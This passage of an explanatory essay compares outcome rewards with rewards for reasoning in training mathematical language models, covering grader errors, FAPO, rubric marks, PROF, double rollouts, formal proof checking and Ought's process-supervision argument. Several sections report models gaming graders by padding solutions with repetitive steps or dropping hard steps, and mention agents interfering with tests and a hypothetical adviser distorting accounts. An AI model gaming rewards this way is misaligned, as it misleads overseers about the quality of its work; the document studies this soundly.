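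Correcting the training labels raised the average ProcessBench score of Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model from 30.4 to 44.3, and adding repeated training raised it to 57.4. On the hardest problems, however, the model found the first wrong step in only 33 percent of flawed solutions. The Qwen reward model they tested scored 73.5, but it was trained on about twelve times as many samples. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes how the Qwen model's developers combined continuation-based labels with a language model's judgment of the steps.

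The correction removes only some of the luck. In the train problem, it would discard the continuation that goes back and changes 70 to 80, but keep the one that writes 25 and gets the right total by accident. It would also keep continuations that use the correct figure without mentioning the error. These may be common, since the DeepSeek models described earlier openly corrected fewer than 6 percent of planted errors. The repeated training might fix some of these labels, but it relies on a reward model that learned from them.

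### Graders that reject sound work

If a trainer tells the grader to be strict, the grader can reject correct proofs as well as flawed ones. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six models judge olympiad proofs that experts had already graded, and tried three sets of instructions. With the strictest instructions, which required a check of every step, most models rejected nearly all the flawed proofs, but the models also rejected many correct ones. For GPT-5.2, average accuracy on correct and flawed proofs fell by about 27 percent. Naik and colleagues suggest that a grader working step by step can miss how the rest of a proof resolves an apparent gap.

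Other graders have rejected good work without being told to be so strict. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system for solving open mathematical problems in which a critic model rejected one solution at every stage, although human referees found it correct, with only minor revisions needed. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), solvers had to prove an "if and only if" statement that was false in one direction. Some solvers gave a valid counterexample, and the graders marked them down for not proving the statement.

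A grader can be too strict about one solution and too lenient about another. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a checker rejected two solutions for reusing an argument without explaining the analogy, but accepted ten that left out an important step. The grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) gave too much credit about as often as too little. It sometimes treated a false general claim that the whole proof depended on as a missing justification.

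Lenient grading does the most damage when sound proofs are rare. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-5 judged 48 flawed proofs of two hard olympiad problems and accepted seven, or about 15 percent. Giving it a reference solution or taking a majority vote of five judgments didn't fix this.

Suppose a lenient grader accepts 90 percent of sound proofs and 15 percent of flawed ones, while a strict grader accepts 60 percent and 2 percent. If half of all proofs are sound, 86 percent of those the lenient grader accepts are sound, compared with 97 percent for the strict one. If only 5 percent are sound, the figures are 24 and 61 percent. The strict grader is then much more trustworthy, but it still rejects 40 percent of the sound proofs, which are the most useful ones for training the model.

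Naik and colleagues also asked whether checking proofs requires the most capable models. Averaged over the three sets of instructions, every grader scored well above chance, with accuracy ranging from 76.6 percent for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models did worse mainly because they accepted more flawed proofs. Sometimes they repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it, and sometimes they invented the missing argument themselves, much as DeepSeek-R1 did for Henry. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes another example, in which a grader justified a high mark by claiming that the student had "implicitly" corrected an error, although nothing in the proof supports this.

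One of Naik and colleagues' remedies uses this habit by asking the model to repair the proof and then reject it if the repairs were more than trivial. This is close to the repair test used earlier for flawed positives, and it would let Henry's missing subtraction pass. Because no single set of instructions caught every error, they used eight sets to produce twelve separate judgments and accepted a proof if at least eight of the judgments were favorable. On one dataset, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy from 75.5 to 85.2 percent, about the level of the leading models.

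So a smaller model with good instructions can match a leading one at grading these proofs, but it needs twelve judgments instead of one, and both are still wrong about one time in seven.

Graders can also give too much credit to reasoning when their task is only to check the answer. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 with a strict program that checks final answers. The paper examined nine responses that GPT-5.5 had accepted and the program had rejected for lacking a marked final answer. Eight stopped partway through the reasoning and never gave an answer.

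### What a formal proof checker settles

Formal proof checkers avoid arguments over how much detail a proof needs. In a system such as Lean, the author writes both the statement and the proof in a formal language with exact rules. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. The outcome doesn't depend on how fluent the proof is or whether its final number is correct. A proof that cancels the 6s in 16/64 would fail because no rule allows that step, even though 16/64 does equal 1/4.

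*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on using language models in economic theory, recommends this kind of check because a prover "cannot satisfy [it] by agreement". It cites a test in which even the strongest model produced proofs of false theorems about 29 percent of the time. The kernel will not accept a proof of a false formal theorem if the axioms are consistent. ProofGrid, described earlier, uses a program to check proofs in a simpler notation.

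The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means the same thing as the original question. In the earlier problem, the largest C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b is 2. Suppose a model answers 1, and someone translates its claim into Lean as "a + b ≥ √(ab) for all positive a and b". That statement is true and has a valid proof, so the kernel will accept it even though the model's answer is wrong. The translation omits the requirement that C be the largest such number.

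Small choices in the translation can also change a problem. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 60 − 90 is 0 if the translator treats Jo's page numbers as natural numbers. Someone therefore has to check that the formal statement matches the original, and a language model may be unreliable at this too. Naik and colleagues note that automatic translation is still difficult because ordinary proofs are varied and ambiguous.

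A successful formal proof doesn't show that the reasoning trace before it was sound. A model can write a confused explanation in English and then a correct proof in Lean, and Lean's kernel checks only the proof.

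## Training that also rewards the reasoning

A grader that makes mistakes can still be useful in training, because its rewards only have to favor sound reasoning on average. Several research groups have tested whether they do by training the same model twice, once with outcome rewards alone and once with a reward that also depends on the reasoning. Most report more right answers with the second reward. It is harder to tell whether the reasoning also improved, because the model that judged the results had often helped produce the rewards.

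### Early experiments

In an early study, *Solving Math Word Problems With Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers, using the school math problems in GSM8K. Both led to similar rates of wrong final answers, but they differed in how often a right answer came with faulty reasoning. According to the summary in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026), training on outcomes alone needed few labels but often produced "flaky" reasoning.

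Uesato and colleagues report that the share of right answers with reasoning errors fell from 14.0 to 3.4 percent. Those figures compare the best earlier result with their own best system, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of switching from feedback on final answers to feedback on reasoning steps.

A year later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people label individual steps and trained a process reward model on the labels. It was better at picking correct solutions out of many candidates than a reward model trained only on final answers. This shows that step labels help choose among finished solutions, which is a different task from training the model that writes them.

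### A smaller reward for flawed solutions

More recent experiments use language models to grade the reasoning during reinforcement learning. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first counted flawed positives in Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had Qwen3-32B check the models' solutions, and it found flaws in 20 to 40 percent of those with right answers. When they then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with outcome rewards, its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its right answers stayed near 30 percent.

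Flawed positives were most common on problems that a model usually got wrong. Flukes make up a larger share of right answers on hard problems anyway, so this pattern doesn't show that flawed solutions help a model reach sound ones. Ding and colleagues draw that conclusion by treating these problems as a stand-in for the early stages of training. Better evidence comes from a training trial in which flawed positives earned the same reward as wrong answers. The model improved more gradually at first than with outcome rewards, but it ended up ahead on the 2024 AIME.

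Their method, flawed-aware policy optimization (FAPO), is designed to keep the fast start and avoid the later drawback. A sound solution gets a reward of 1, a wrong answer gets −1, and a flawed positive gets 0. GRPO then compares each reward with the group's average, so a reward of 0 can reinforce a flawed positive or discourage it, depending on the other rewards in the group. The table shows this for two groups of eight rollouts.

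| Group | Mean reward | Advantage of a sound solution | Advantage of the flawed positive | Advantage of a wrong answer | Flawed positive's advantage with outcome rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sound, 1 flawed, 5 wrong | −0.375 | +1.60 | +0.44 | −0.73 | +1.29 |
| 5 sound, 1 flawed, 2 wrong | 0.375 | +0.73 | −0.44 | −1.60 | +0.58 |

If α is the share of sound rollouts in a group and β the share of wrong ones, the mean reward is α − β. Training therefore makes flawed positives less likely whenever α is greater than β, however many of them the group contains. When most rollouts are wrong, training still makes flawed positives more likely, but much less so than outcome rewards would.

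FAPO also provides a signal when every answer in a group is right, which outcome rewards can't do. In a group with one sound solution and seven flawed positives, the sound one gets an advantage of +2.65. Training can therefore keep favoring sound reasoning after accuracy has reached its limit, provided the grader detects the flaws.

Giving flawed positives a smaller reward offers no protection on problems that the model can't solve soundly. If a group contains one flawed positive and seven wrong answers, the flawed positive has the highest reward in the group. Its advantage is +2.65, the same as a lucky guess gets with outcome rewards, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference in reward. The unlearnable problems that Chen and colleagues studied would probably produce many such groups.

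The method needs a fast grader that ignores trivial faults. Qwen3-4B caught 98 percent of the flawed positives in a test that Ding and colleagues assembled from ProcessBench, but only 69 percent of the solutions it flagged were actually flawed. Models of this kind often flagged minor issues such as unsimplified fractions. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B further on solutions that Qwen3-32B had labeled.

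A grader can also be right by luck. If it only has to judge whether a solution contains an error, it can answer correctly without finding one. The training therefore reduces its reward when it points to the wrong step. For example, if a ten-step solution first goes wrong at step 3 and the grader names step 8, its reward drops from 1 to 0.5. After this training, the grader caught 91 percent of the flawed positives, and 88 percent of the solutions it flagged were flawed, which is slightly better than Qwen3-32B.

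Qwen2.5-32B averaged 54.8 percent accuracy on six tests when trained with FAPO, compared with 51.0 percent when trained with outcome rewards. Ding and colleagues also checked the reasoning behind right answers on three of the tests.

| Test | Flawed share according to Qwen3-32B, outcome rewards → FAPO | Flawed solutions found by people in 20 right answers, outcome rewards → FAPO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.5% → 7.1% | 4 → 2 |
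| AIME 2025 | 10.9% → 1.7% | 1 → 0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | 45.7% → 42.0% | 10 → 7 |

The grader that supplied the rewards was trained on Qwen3-32B's labels, so Qwen3-32B is not an independent judge here. The human check is independent of those labels but small. In total, people found flaws in 15 of 60 solutions from the model with outcome rewards and 9 of 60 from the FAPO model, a difference that could easily be chance. Both Qwen3-32B and the human judges found far more flawed reasoning on the multiple-choice test, where the right answer is easier to guess.

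A harsher penalty might work better. In a trial with the 7-billion-parameter model, performance rose from 32.1 with outcome rewards to 36.8 with FAPO's standard setting. It reached 39.6 with a setting that starts to discourage flawed positives once there are more than half as many sound solutions as wrong answers. Under this setting, the paper's formula gives a flawed positive −1/3 instead of 0. (The paper lists −1/3 as the size of the penalty, which would make it a bonus.) Encouraging flawed solutions early may therefore matter less than the stepping-stone idea suggests.

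### Marks against a rubric

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, the source of the six kinds of flaw described earlier, replaces the outcome reward with a mark out of ten. For each training problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric, a list of what any valid solution must do. The researchers gave Gemini an example rubric for a proof that four points form a square. It awards 1 point for stating what has to be shown, 6 for calculating the necessary properties, such as equal sides and a right angle, and 3 for drawing the conclusion. Gemini then marked sample solutions against its own rubrics. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reproduce these marks and used it to supply the rewards.

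The marks are only a rough guide to soundness. Among solutions with right answers, 98.2 percent of those with a mark of 0 were flawed, but so were 17.6 percent of those with full marks.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B once with outcome rewards and once with these marks. The outcome-trained version solved 26.7 percent of the 2024 AIME problems (8 of 30) within 1,024 attempts when Gemini also had to accept the reasoning. The rubric-trained version solved 62.6 percent, or roughly 19 problems. Counting right answers alone would add 21.3 points to its score, because on about one problem in five it reached the right answer only through reasoning that Gemini rejected.

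Gemini wrote the rubrics, marked the training data and judged the results. People also graded both models' solutions to a mix of easier and harder problems, with four attempts at each. They found 251 sound solutions from the outcome-trained model and 304 from the rubric-trained one, but the number of right answers with flawed reasoning was almost the same, at 152 and 153. The flawed share of right answers fell only from 38 to 33 percent, which could be chance.

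This modest change is compatible with the large gain on the AIME. With 1,024 attempts, a problem counts as solved even if the model very rarely produces a sound solution, so producing them slightly more often can add many problems to the total. Bias in the judge is a less likely explanation, because Gemini agreed with people on about 88 percent of the right answers from each model.

The researchers also report that miracle steps fell by 71 percent, from 175 to 50. They left out every flawed solution that Gemini had given full marks under the rubric, reasoning that rubric rewards couldn't have corrected it. But a model trained on rubric marks should produce more solutions that earn full marks, including flawed ones, so the real fall may be smaller.

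Errors that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. One of them occurs in the earlier problem about a point that goes through six rounds of moves, which the outcome-trained model got right by luck. The rubric-trained model proved that the six rounds cancel out, then wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) while checking the result.

Both solutions count as flawed positives, but only the outcome-trained model reached the correct answer by luck. The reasoning may therefore have improved even though the totals, 152 and 153, are nearly equal. The researchers attribute the extra slips to longer, more complete solutions, which give more chances to slip.

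It isn't clear how much the rubrics contributed. Gemini is a much stronger model than the one in training, and its scores might have helped without any rubric. The researchers acknowledge this but say a comparison without rubrics would have cost too much. They estimate that scoring every step directly would take about 200 calls to Gemini per problem, while writing a rubric takes one.

### When the process reward becomes the target

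A model can raise its score for reasoning without reasoning any better. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested a common way to combine the two kinds of reward, adding the average score from a process reward model to the outcome reward. The model being trained learned to write long solutions full of repetitive steps, which raised its average. Its accuracy on five mathematics tests was 47.3 percent, compared with 49.9 percent for outcome rewards alone. The drop was larger for a small Llama model, from 23.6 to 15.7 percent.

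Ding and colleagues had the opposite problem when they rewarded the proportion of steps before the first error. The model wrote down only the steps it was confident about. A four-step solution with an error in its third step scores one half. If the model leaves out that step, the remaining three may earn full marks, even though the solution is now missing its difficult part. Performance rose quickly at first and then stalled.

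In July 2026, Palandye and colleagues found a conflict between accuracy and sound reasoning, although their abstract reports the reverse. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K with five rewards. Their process reward is the share of the model's steps that match a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions that are much too long. They also judged whether the traces for 45 of the test questions were logically well formed.

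| Reward | Right answers on GSM8K | Valid traces on 45 questions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | Not reported |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |

The process reward alone produced the most right answers and the fewest valid traces. Its traces differed in length from the reference solutions by an average of 6.5 steps, compared with 3.6 for the outcome reward. These results contradict the abstract's claims that traces from the process reward were more valid than those from outcome rewards and closer in length to the reference solutions.

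One likely reason is that this reward checks numbers and ignores the argument that connects them. A step can match the reference calculation even if the surrounding text contradicts it, and a valid step from a different method may receive no reward. Adding a small outcome reward seems to have helped, but Palandye and colleagues trained each version only once and advise readers to treat the differences in accuracy as only indicative. The validity figures are even less certain, since 22 percent represents just 10 of 45 traces.

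### Choosing which rollouts to learn from

Ye and colleagues kept the outcome reward and used the process reward model only to choose which rollouts to include in the update. Their filter, PROF, generates more rollouts than it needs and keeps as even a mix of right and wrong answers as it can. If 10 of 16 rollouts are right and it has to keep 8, it keeps the four right answers with the highest average step scores and four of the six wrong ones. One version picks the wrong answers at random, and another keeps those with the lowest step scores.

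PROF drops solutions with doubtful reasoning from the update, so training neither penalizes nor reinforces them. The model has less to gain from adding repetitive steps, because a higher step score can't increase the reward. PROF also ranks right answers lower if they have only one step or too many. Unlike the combined reward, it didn't cause runaway growth in solution length.

The filter finds flawed positives only modestly better than chance. Among solutions from an untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that reached the right answer, Anthropic's Claude judged 26 percent to be flawed. Discarding the half of these solutions with the lowest step scores removed 66 percent of the flawed ones, while discarding half at random would remove about 50 percent. About 18 percent of the remaining solutions were still flawed.

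PROF helps least on problems where right answers are rare and often lucky. If only 3 of 16 rollouts are right, it keeps all three, whatever their step scores, to make the mix of right and wrong rollouts as even as possible.

The better version of PROF improved accuracy modestly over outcome rewards on the five mathematics tests, from 49.9 to 51.7 percent with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 23.6 to 25.4 percent with the Llama model. Ye and colleagues write that both versions consistently beat outcome rewards, but the version that also ranks wrong answers scored 22.7 percent with Llama, which is lower than outcome rewards.

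Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked for flaws in the reasoning behind the trained Qwen models' right answers. It found them in 8 percent of the answers after training with outcome rewards and 6 percent after training with PROF, which is a small improvement. Claude played no part in the filter, so it is a more independent judge than Qwen3-32B was for FAPO.

Both figures are far below the 26 percent before training, which suggests that outcome rewards had already removed most of the flaws. Ding and colleagues saw no such drop when they trained the same Qwen model with outcome rewards. But they used a different judge and different training problems, and examined rollouts from training instead of answers to test questions. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

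### Finishing the same trace eight times

In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA reward reasoning without grading its steps. They cut each reasoning trace at 90 percent of its length and have the model finish it eight times. The share of these continuations that reach the right answer replaces the original reward.

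Suppose a rollout ends with a correct guess, but only two of its eight continuations give the right answer. Its reward falls from 1 to 0.25. Another rollout ends with a careless mistake, but seven of its eight continuations are right, so its reward rises from 0 to 0.875. If a rollout with a wrong answer gets a positive advantage, the method replaces it with one of its correct continuations so that training doesn't reinforce the mistake.

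Qian and colleagues first used this procedure to measure how robust right answers were in two models with 30 billion parameters. When they truncated short, correct rollouts on hard problems, only 74 percent of the continuations were right on average. Continuations of longer rollouts were right more often. Developers who give extra rewards for short solutions to save computation may therefore be disproportionately rewarding guesses.

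The researchers describe the short rollouts as low in quality, but the average doesn't show that they are. The same average could come from a mixture of lucky guesses and secure solutions, or from sound solutions that leave a difficult calculation to the end.

The new reward measures how likely the model is to get the right answer from a given point, as automatic step labels do. It can catch a guess in the last tenth of the trace, such as the unsupported choice of C in the rounding question, but not luck that comes before the cut. In the train problem, once the model has written 70 minutes and 25 minutes, most continuations will add them to get 95 and earn the reward. A model that recalls the answer early in its trace will usually keep its reward too.

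A trace cut at 99 percent often already contains the answer, so the continuations reveal little, and the model gained much less on two of the three AIME tests. Training made the model worse with cuts at 25 percent or earlier, where the average reflects the difficulty of the problem more than the quality of the trace.

The method's best result was on the 2026 AIME, where NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano scored 89.6 percent before this training, 91.5 percent after training with outcome rewards, and 95.4 percent with double rollouts. The last two scores differ by little more than one of the test's 30 problems. For each training run, Qian and colleagues picked the saved version of the model with the highest total score on the tests they report. They did this for every method, so it doesn't obviously favor theirs, but it makes all the scores higher than one would expect on a new test.

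The gains were less consistent in programming. On the newer of two sets of coding problems, double rollouts did not give either model its best score. Qian and colleagues didn't grade the trained models' reasoning, so their results show that answers improved but not whether fewer of the correct ones were lucky.

### Reasoning that a second model has to use

In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) address a different weakness, that a model's answer may not depend on its own trace. They train one model to write only the reasoning. A second model, which doesn't change during training, reads it and produces the answer. Half of the reward depends on whether the answer is right. The other half is a quality score for the reasoning, multiplied by how much the reasoning raises the second model's success rate.

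For example, if the second model solves a problem 30 percent of the time alone and 80 percent of the time with the reasoning, the improvement is 0.5. Multiplying that by a quality score of 0.8 gives 0.4. Reasoning that looks good but makes no difference to the answer adds nothing to this part of the reward.

With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on four mathematics tests to 69.2 percent, compared with 64.7 percent when the reward depended only on the second model's answers. The gain was less than one point for Qwen3-4B. The method rewards reasoning that the answer depends on, but that reasoning can still be unsound. If the first model reaches the right number by luck and passes it on, the second model's success rate will rise, and only the quality score can lower the trace's reward.

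### Costs and independent checks

The methods differ in how much computation they add and in who checked the reasoning after training.

| Method | Extra work during training | Grader for the reasoning | Later check of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAPO | Less than 20% more training time | A 4-billion-parameter model | Qwen3-32B, which had labeled the grader's training data; people, on 60 right answers per model |
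| Rubric rewards | One rubric per problem, then a mark for every rollout | A 4-billion-parameter model that learned from Gemini | Gemini; people, on more than 400 right answers per model |
| PROF | Extra rollouts, typically twice as many as the update uses, and a score for every step | A process reward model with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Double rollouts | About twice as much computation for rollouts | None | None |
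| Matching steps to a reference | A worked solution for every problem | A program that compares numbers | Validity ratings and an error analysis by GPT-4o, on 45 questions |

A method could also improve accuracy by using more computation, regardless of what it rewards. Ye and colleagues tested this by training with outcome rewards using the same total amount of computation as PROF, and PROF still produced more right answers. Its advantage was especially clear on problems that the untrained model never solved. PROF also did almost as well with the smaller process reward model, scoring 51.0 percent instead of 51.7, so it may not need a particularly good grader to improve accuracy.

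Qian and colleagues gave ordinary GRPO 128 rollouts per problem instead of 16, so each update took eight times as much compute. The larger groups did worse than the smaller ones in eight of ten comparisons across two models and five tests. Double rollouts reached their best score in fewer updates than ordinary GRPO in three of the four training settings, so they needed less total compute than their compute per update suggests.

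## The case for and against judging models by outcomes alone

Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer adds cost, and the experiments so far leave it unclear how much sounder the reasoning becomes. A developer might therefore ask why anyone should judge the reasoning at all if the answers are right. One argument for doing so starts from lucky correct answers:

1. An outcome reward cannot distinguish a lucky success from a sound one.
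2. Training makes whatever it rewards more common.
3. Lucky methods fail when conditions change.
4. Some tasks have no outcome that anyone can check, so people have to rely on the method.
5. Therefore, a model trained on outcomes alone may use methods that people shouldn't rely on, and on some tasks nobody will find out.

### What the argument needs

The opening premise is true by definition, but the claim about training is too strong. Training makes a method rarer if it succeeds less often than the alternatives, which is why Wen and colleagues expect outcome rewards to improve reasoning. The argument still works, though, if some lucky methods succeed often enough to survive training. The shortcut in the earlier example was right 80 percent of the time and survived for many updates. One-off coincidences usually won't survive, because a model that keeps making arithmetic errors will seldom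 make two that cancel exactly, as happened in the train problem.

The claim that lucky methods fail is easier to dispute, because the meaning of "lucky" has changed. At first, a success was lucky if the written steps didn't support the answer. Now a method is lucky if it worked only because of the particular problems it was given. A model that relies on the "altogether" cue can write faultless steps and still fail on other problems. The DeepSeek models that recovered from planted errors without mentioning them had probably computed the answer soundly outside the written steps, and that computation might work just as well on new problems.

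So the argument needs another assumption, that right answers with bad written reasoning tend to come from methods that fail elsewhere. This is plausible for guesses and recalled answers but doubtful for sound computation that the model didn't write down. To test it directly, researchers could take problems a model had answered correctly, match those with sound written reasoning to equally difficult ones without it, and compare the model's accuracy on altered versions of each.

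The premise that some tasks can't be checked doesn't depend on models getting right answers by luck. Even if a model had reached every correct answer in training by sound reasoning, someone who asked it for a 30-year forecast would still have to judge the forecast by the reasoning behind it. Shortcuts are also more worrying on such tasks. When a shortcut stops working on a mathematics test, the score drops, but a bad 30-year forecast may look fine for decades.

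### Ought's proposal

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued from tasks of this kind in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), written for Ought, a research organization that was building an AI research assistant called Elicit. They contrasted outcome-based systems, which are optimized as a whole for their final results, with process-based systems. A process-based system divides the task into parts that people understand, and people supervise the reasoning steps directly.

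People already trust some things because of how they were produced. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan well. Archeologists can't directly check the age of the oldest stone tools, but they date them by the surrounding sediment, whose iron-bearing minerals record the earth's magnetic field at the time the layer formed.

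Machine learning improves fastest where results come back quickly. Stuhlmüller and Byun worried that AI would therefore become good at holding people's attention and persuading them in short conversations, while falling behind on policy, long-range forecasting and research into AI safety.

Their remedy is to break a long task into short ones that each make sense alone, so that people can demonstrate them and judge the results. A question-answering system might have one network that turns questions into web searches, another that picks relevant passages, and a third that summarizes long answers. Developers would train each network on people's demonstrations of its task or feedback on its work. An outcome-based system would instead use a single network that maps questions to answers.

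This proposal is more demanding than the process rewards in the previous section, which train a single network by grading what it writes. A single network can compute an answer without writing the computation down. Ought wanted to limit computation that nobody can interpret, and separate networks that pass readable text to one another leave less room for it. The mixed results of FAPO and similar methods are therefore weak evidence for or against the proposal.

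Stuhlmüller and Byun also argue that outcome-based training will become dangerous as models become more capable. Developers can't measure everything they care about, so they optimize a proxy, which doesn't fully separate good results from ones that only seem good. A business adviser trained on returns might find it easier to distort the accounts than to run the company well. An adviser trained on process would instead imitate decisions that a supervisor, helped by AI tools, judged to be good in advance. Stuhlmüller and Byun call this "safety by construction" because people would know what each part of the system does and why it should do it well.

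The two early papers on step-by-step feedback give similar reasons. Uesato and colleagues argued that feedback on steps selects for reasoning that people can understand, whereas optimizing for outcomes may favor strategies that nobody understands if those are the easiest way to get good results. Lightman and colleagues wrote that step feedback directly rewards a model for following reasoning that people approve. They added that safer methods can reduce performance, a loss known as an alignment tax, but that step feedback seemed to improve performance in mathematics.

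Ought was less optimistic about performance, and conceded in its proposal that end-to-end training will almost always do better on any single measure. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end training replaced the earlier structured systems. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that an advanced process-based system might protect its own structure by having one component reject changes that improved the results but made the roles of the parts less clear. A reader objected that the people running such a system would be under pressure to improve its results and would have little reason to include that rule. The use of outcome rewards in mathematical reasoning since then is more consistent with this objection than with what Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped.

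### Methods that people understand and endorse

If safety requires that people understand and endorse a method, that requirement is separate from correctness. People can endorse a method that gives a wrong answer, and a method can be reliable even when no one is in a position to endorse it.

Ought's main example of an endorsed method is a review of the evidence on iron supplements. The reviewer first settles what kind of iron and what benefits the question is about, then searches for papers. For each study, the reviewer asks whether it addresses the question, whether the participants were similar to the person asking, whether it is a randomized trial or combines several, and whether the risk of bias is acceptable. The reviewer excludes studies that fail any of these tests and summarizes the rest. If none are left, the reviewer relaxes the question and starts again.

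Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that this process is far from great, and it can go wrong. If researchers had left trials unpublished because they found no benefit, the reviewer could follow every step correctly and still overestimate the effect of iron.

MuZero, a program from Google DeepMind, is the opposite case. It reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human games or hard-coded rules. One of its three parts takes a state and a move and returns the next state, as a model of the game would. Training adjusts all three parts together to win more games and keep them consistent with one another, so that part doesn't have to represent anything a player would recognize. MuZero's method is reliable, but people can't endorse its steps as they can those of the review.

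The main advantage of an endorsed method is that people can find and fix its errors. A reviewer who hears about the unpublished trials knows to change the search for papers. Endorsement can also rule out unacceptable methods. A business adviser might raise profits by deceiving customers, and a reward based on returns would count that as success. In chess, the rules already exclude unacceptable moves, so endorsing the program's method would add little safety.

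A reviewer can approve every step without understanding the whole. A program can have thousands of lines that each make sense and still do something its programmers never expected.

Endorsement doesn't rule out luck either. Suppose iron does help, but the only trial that passes the reviewer's filters is a well-disguised fabrication. The reviewer has used a sensible method and reached a true conclusion, yet doesn't know that iron helps.

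### Whether a reliable shortcut is good enough

A reliabilist, who judges a method by how often it leads to the truth, may see nothing wrong with a shortcut that works. Language models seem to do short sums with a collection of heuristics, which doesn't make the answers worse if they are nearly always right. MuZero supports this view even better, because few people would trade it for a weaker program whose moves they could understand.

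But a method's reliability depends on the mix of problems. Suppose a shortcut is always right on ordinary problems and always wrong on trick questions, while a careful method is right 92 percent of the time on both. If 4 percent of the training problems are trick questions, the shortcut scores 96 percent and looks better. If trick questions make up 30 percent of the problems in later use, the shortcut scores 70 percent and the careful method still scores 92 percent.

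A reliabilist can accept all of this and say that the shortcut is reliable in one setting and unreliable in the other. The disagreement is then about how to tell whether a method is reliable. In Go and chess, the rules stay the same and every game has a result, so the reliabilist is right that a good record is enough. 30-year forecasts can't be checked in time to build such a record, so the main evidence available is the method itself. This may be poor evidence, since people can endorse a way of forecasting that has never worked.

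### Whether better problems would remove the luck

A defender of outcome rewards could also answer that a model is unlikely to keep guessing correctly. If a trainer rewards the model only when it answers five versions of a question correctly, a model that guesses among five options will earn the reward once in 3,125 tries instead of once in five. A model that has memorized one answer will fail when the numbers change. The reward still depends only on answers, so nobody has to grade the reasoning. Pang and Wang's puzzles support this approach, since changing the training problems was enough to make the model use a better method more often.

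How well it works depends on the pattern of the shortcut's failures. Suppose sound reasoning gets each version right 90 percent of the time and a shortcut gets it right 80 percent of the time, with all errors independent. The chances of getting five versions right are

$$0.9^5\approx 0.59 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8^5\approx 0.33,$$

so the gap grows from 10 points to 26. But shortcuts rarely fail at random. If this one works on every version of 80 percent of the questions and on no version of the rest, it earns the reward 80 percent of the time and beats sound reasoning, which is right on all five only 59 percent of the time.

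The extra versions therefore have to include some where the shortcut fails, like the problem about how many of the 12 apples belong to Ben. The trainer can write those only after suspecting the shortcut or finding it by searching for unexpected failures.

Making the problems harder can be counterproductive, because right answers to hard problems are more often lucky. Having more problems with known answers helps with forecasting or policy only if the habits a model learns in mathematics carry over to those fields.

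### Whether approval excludes better methods

People who grade steps may reject good methods that they don't recognize. If trainers had rewarded MuZero only for moves that an expert could justify, it might never have found moves that experts had overlooked. Palandye and colleagues' process reward had a cruder version of this fault because it matched steps to a reference solution.

However, a grader can approve steps without prescribing them. Someone checking a proof can decide whether each line follows without having thought of it first. Where the rules of valid inference are exact, people can endorse the rules and let the model find its own route. A program that checks formal proofs, for example, will accept a valid argument even if it is unfamiliar.

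Hiring and product launches have no such rules. A supervisor can approve only what looks good in advance, and may reject a good idea that nobody can yet justify. Ought suggests a compromise in which the system takes several options that look about equally good to the supervisor and picks the one with the best predicted long-term results. This would still miss the best option if it looked worse at the time. That loss is easier to accept when a bad decision could do serious harm than when it would cost a little money.

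### Whether models can game the grader

Stuhlmüller and Byun say that a model can't game outcome measures if there are none. But a supervisor's approval is also a measure, and a model can learn to produce whatever gets approved. The models that padded their solutions or left out difficult steps did this.

Models can also game outcome checks. For example, an agent that can act on a computer may find ways to interfere with the test. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI responded to a series of security incidents involving its agents by recommending that people and AI agents check the training data, and that developers tune graders to penalize models that try to exploit the test environment. Such graders judge what the model did as well as whether it succeeded.

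So vulnerability to gaming doesn't by itself favor either kind of reward, but the likely harm may differ. Padding in a written solution wastes the reader's time and may hide a gap in the reasoning, while tampering with a sensor or a company's accounts does damage outside the text. Trainers can also give a reasoning grader less influence, as PROF does, but a model could still learn to write solutions that the filter keeps.

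### Private reasoning and submitted proofs

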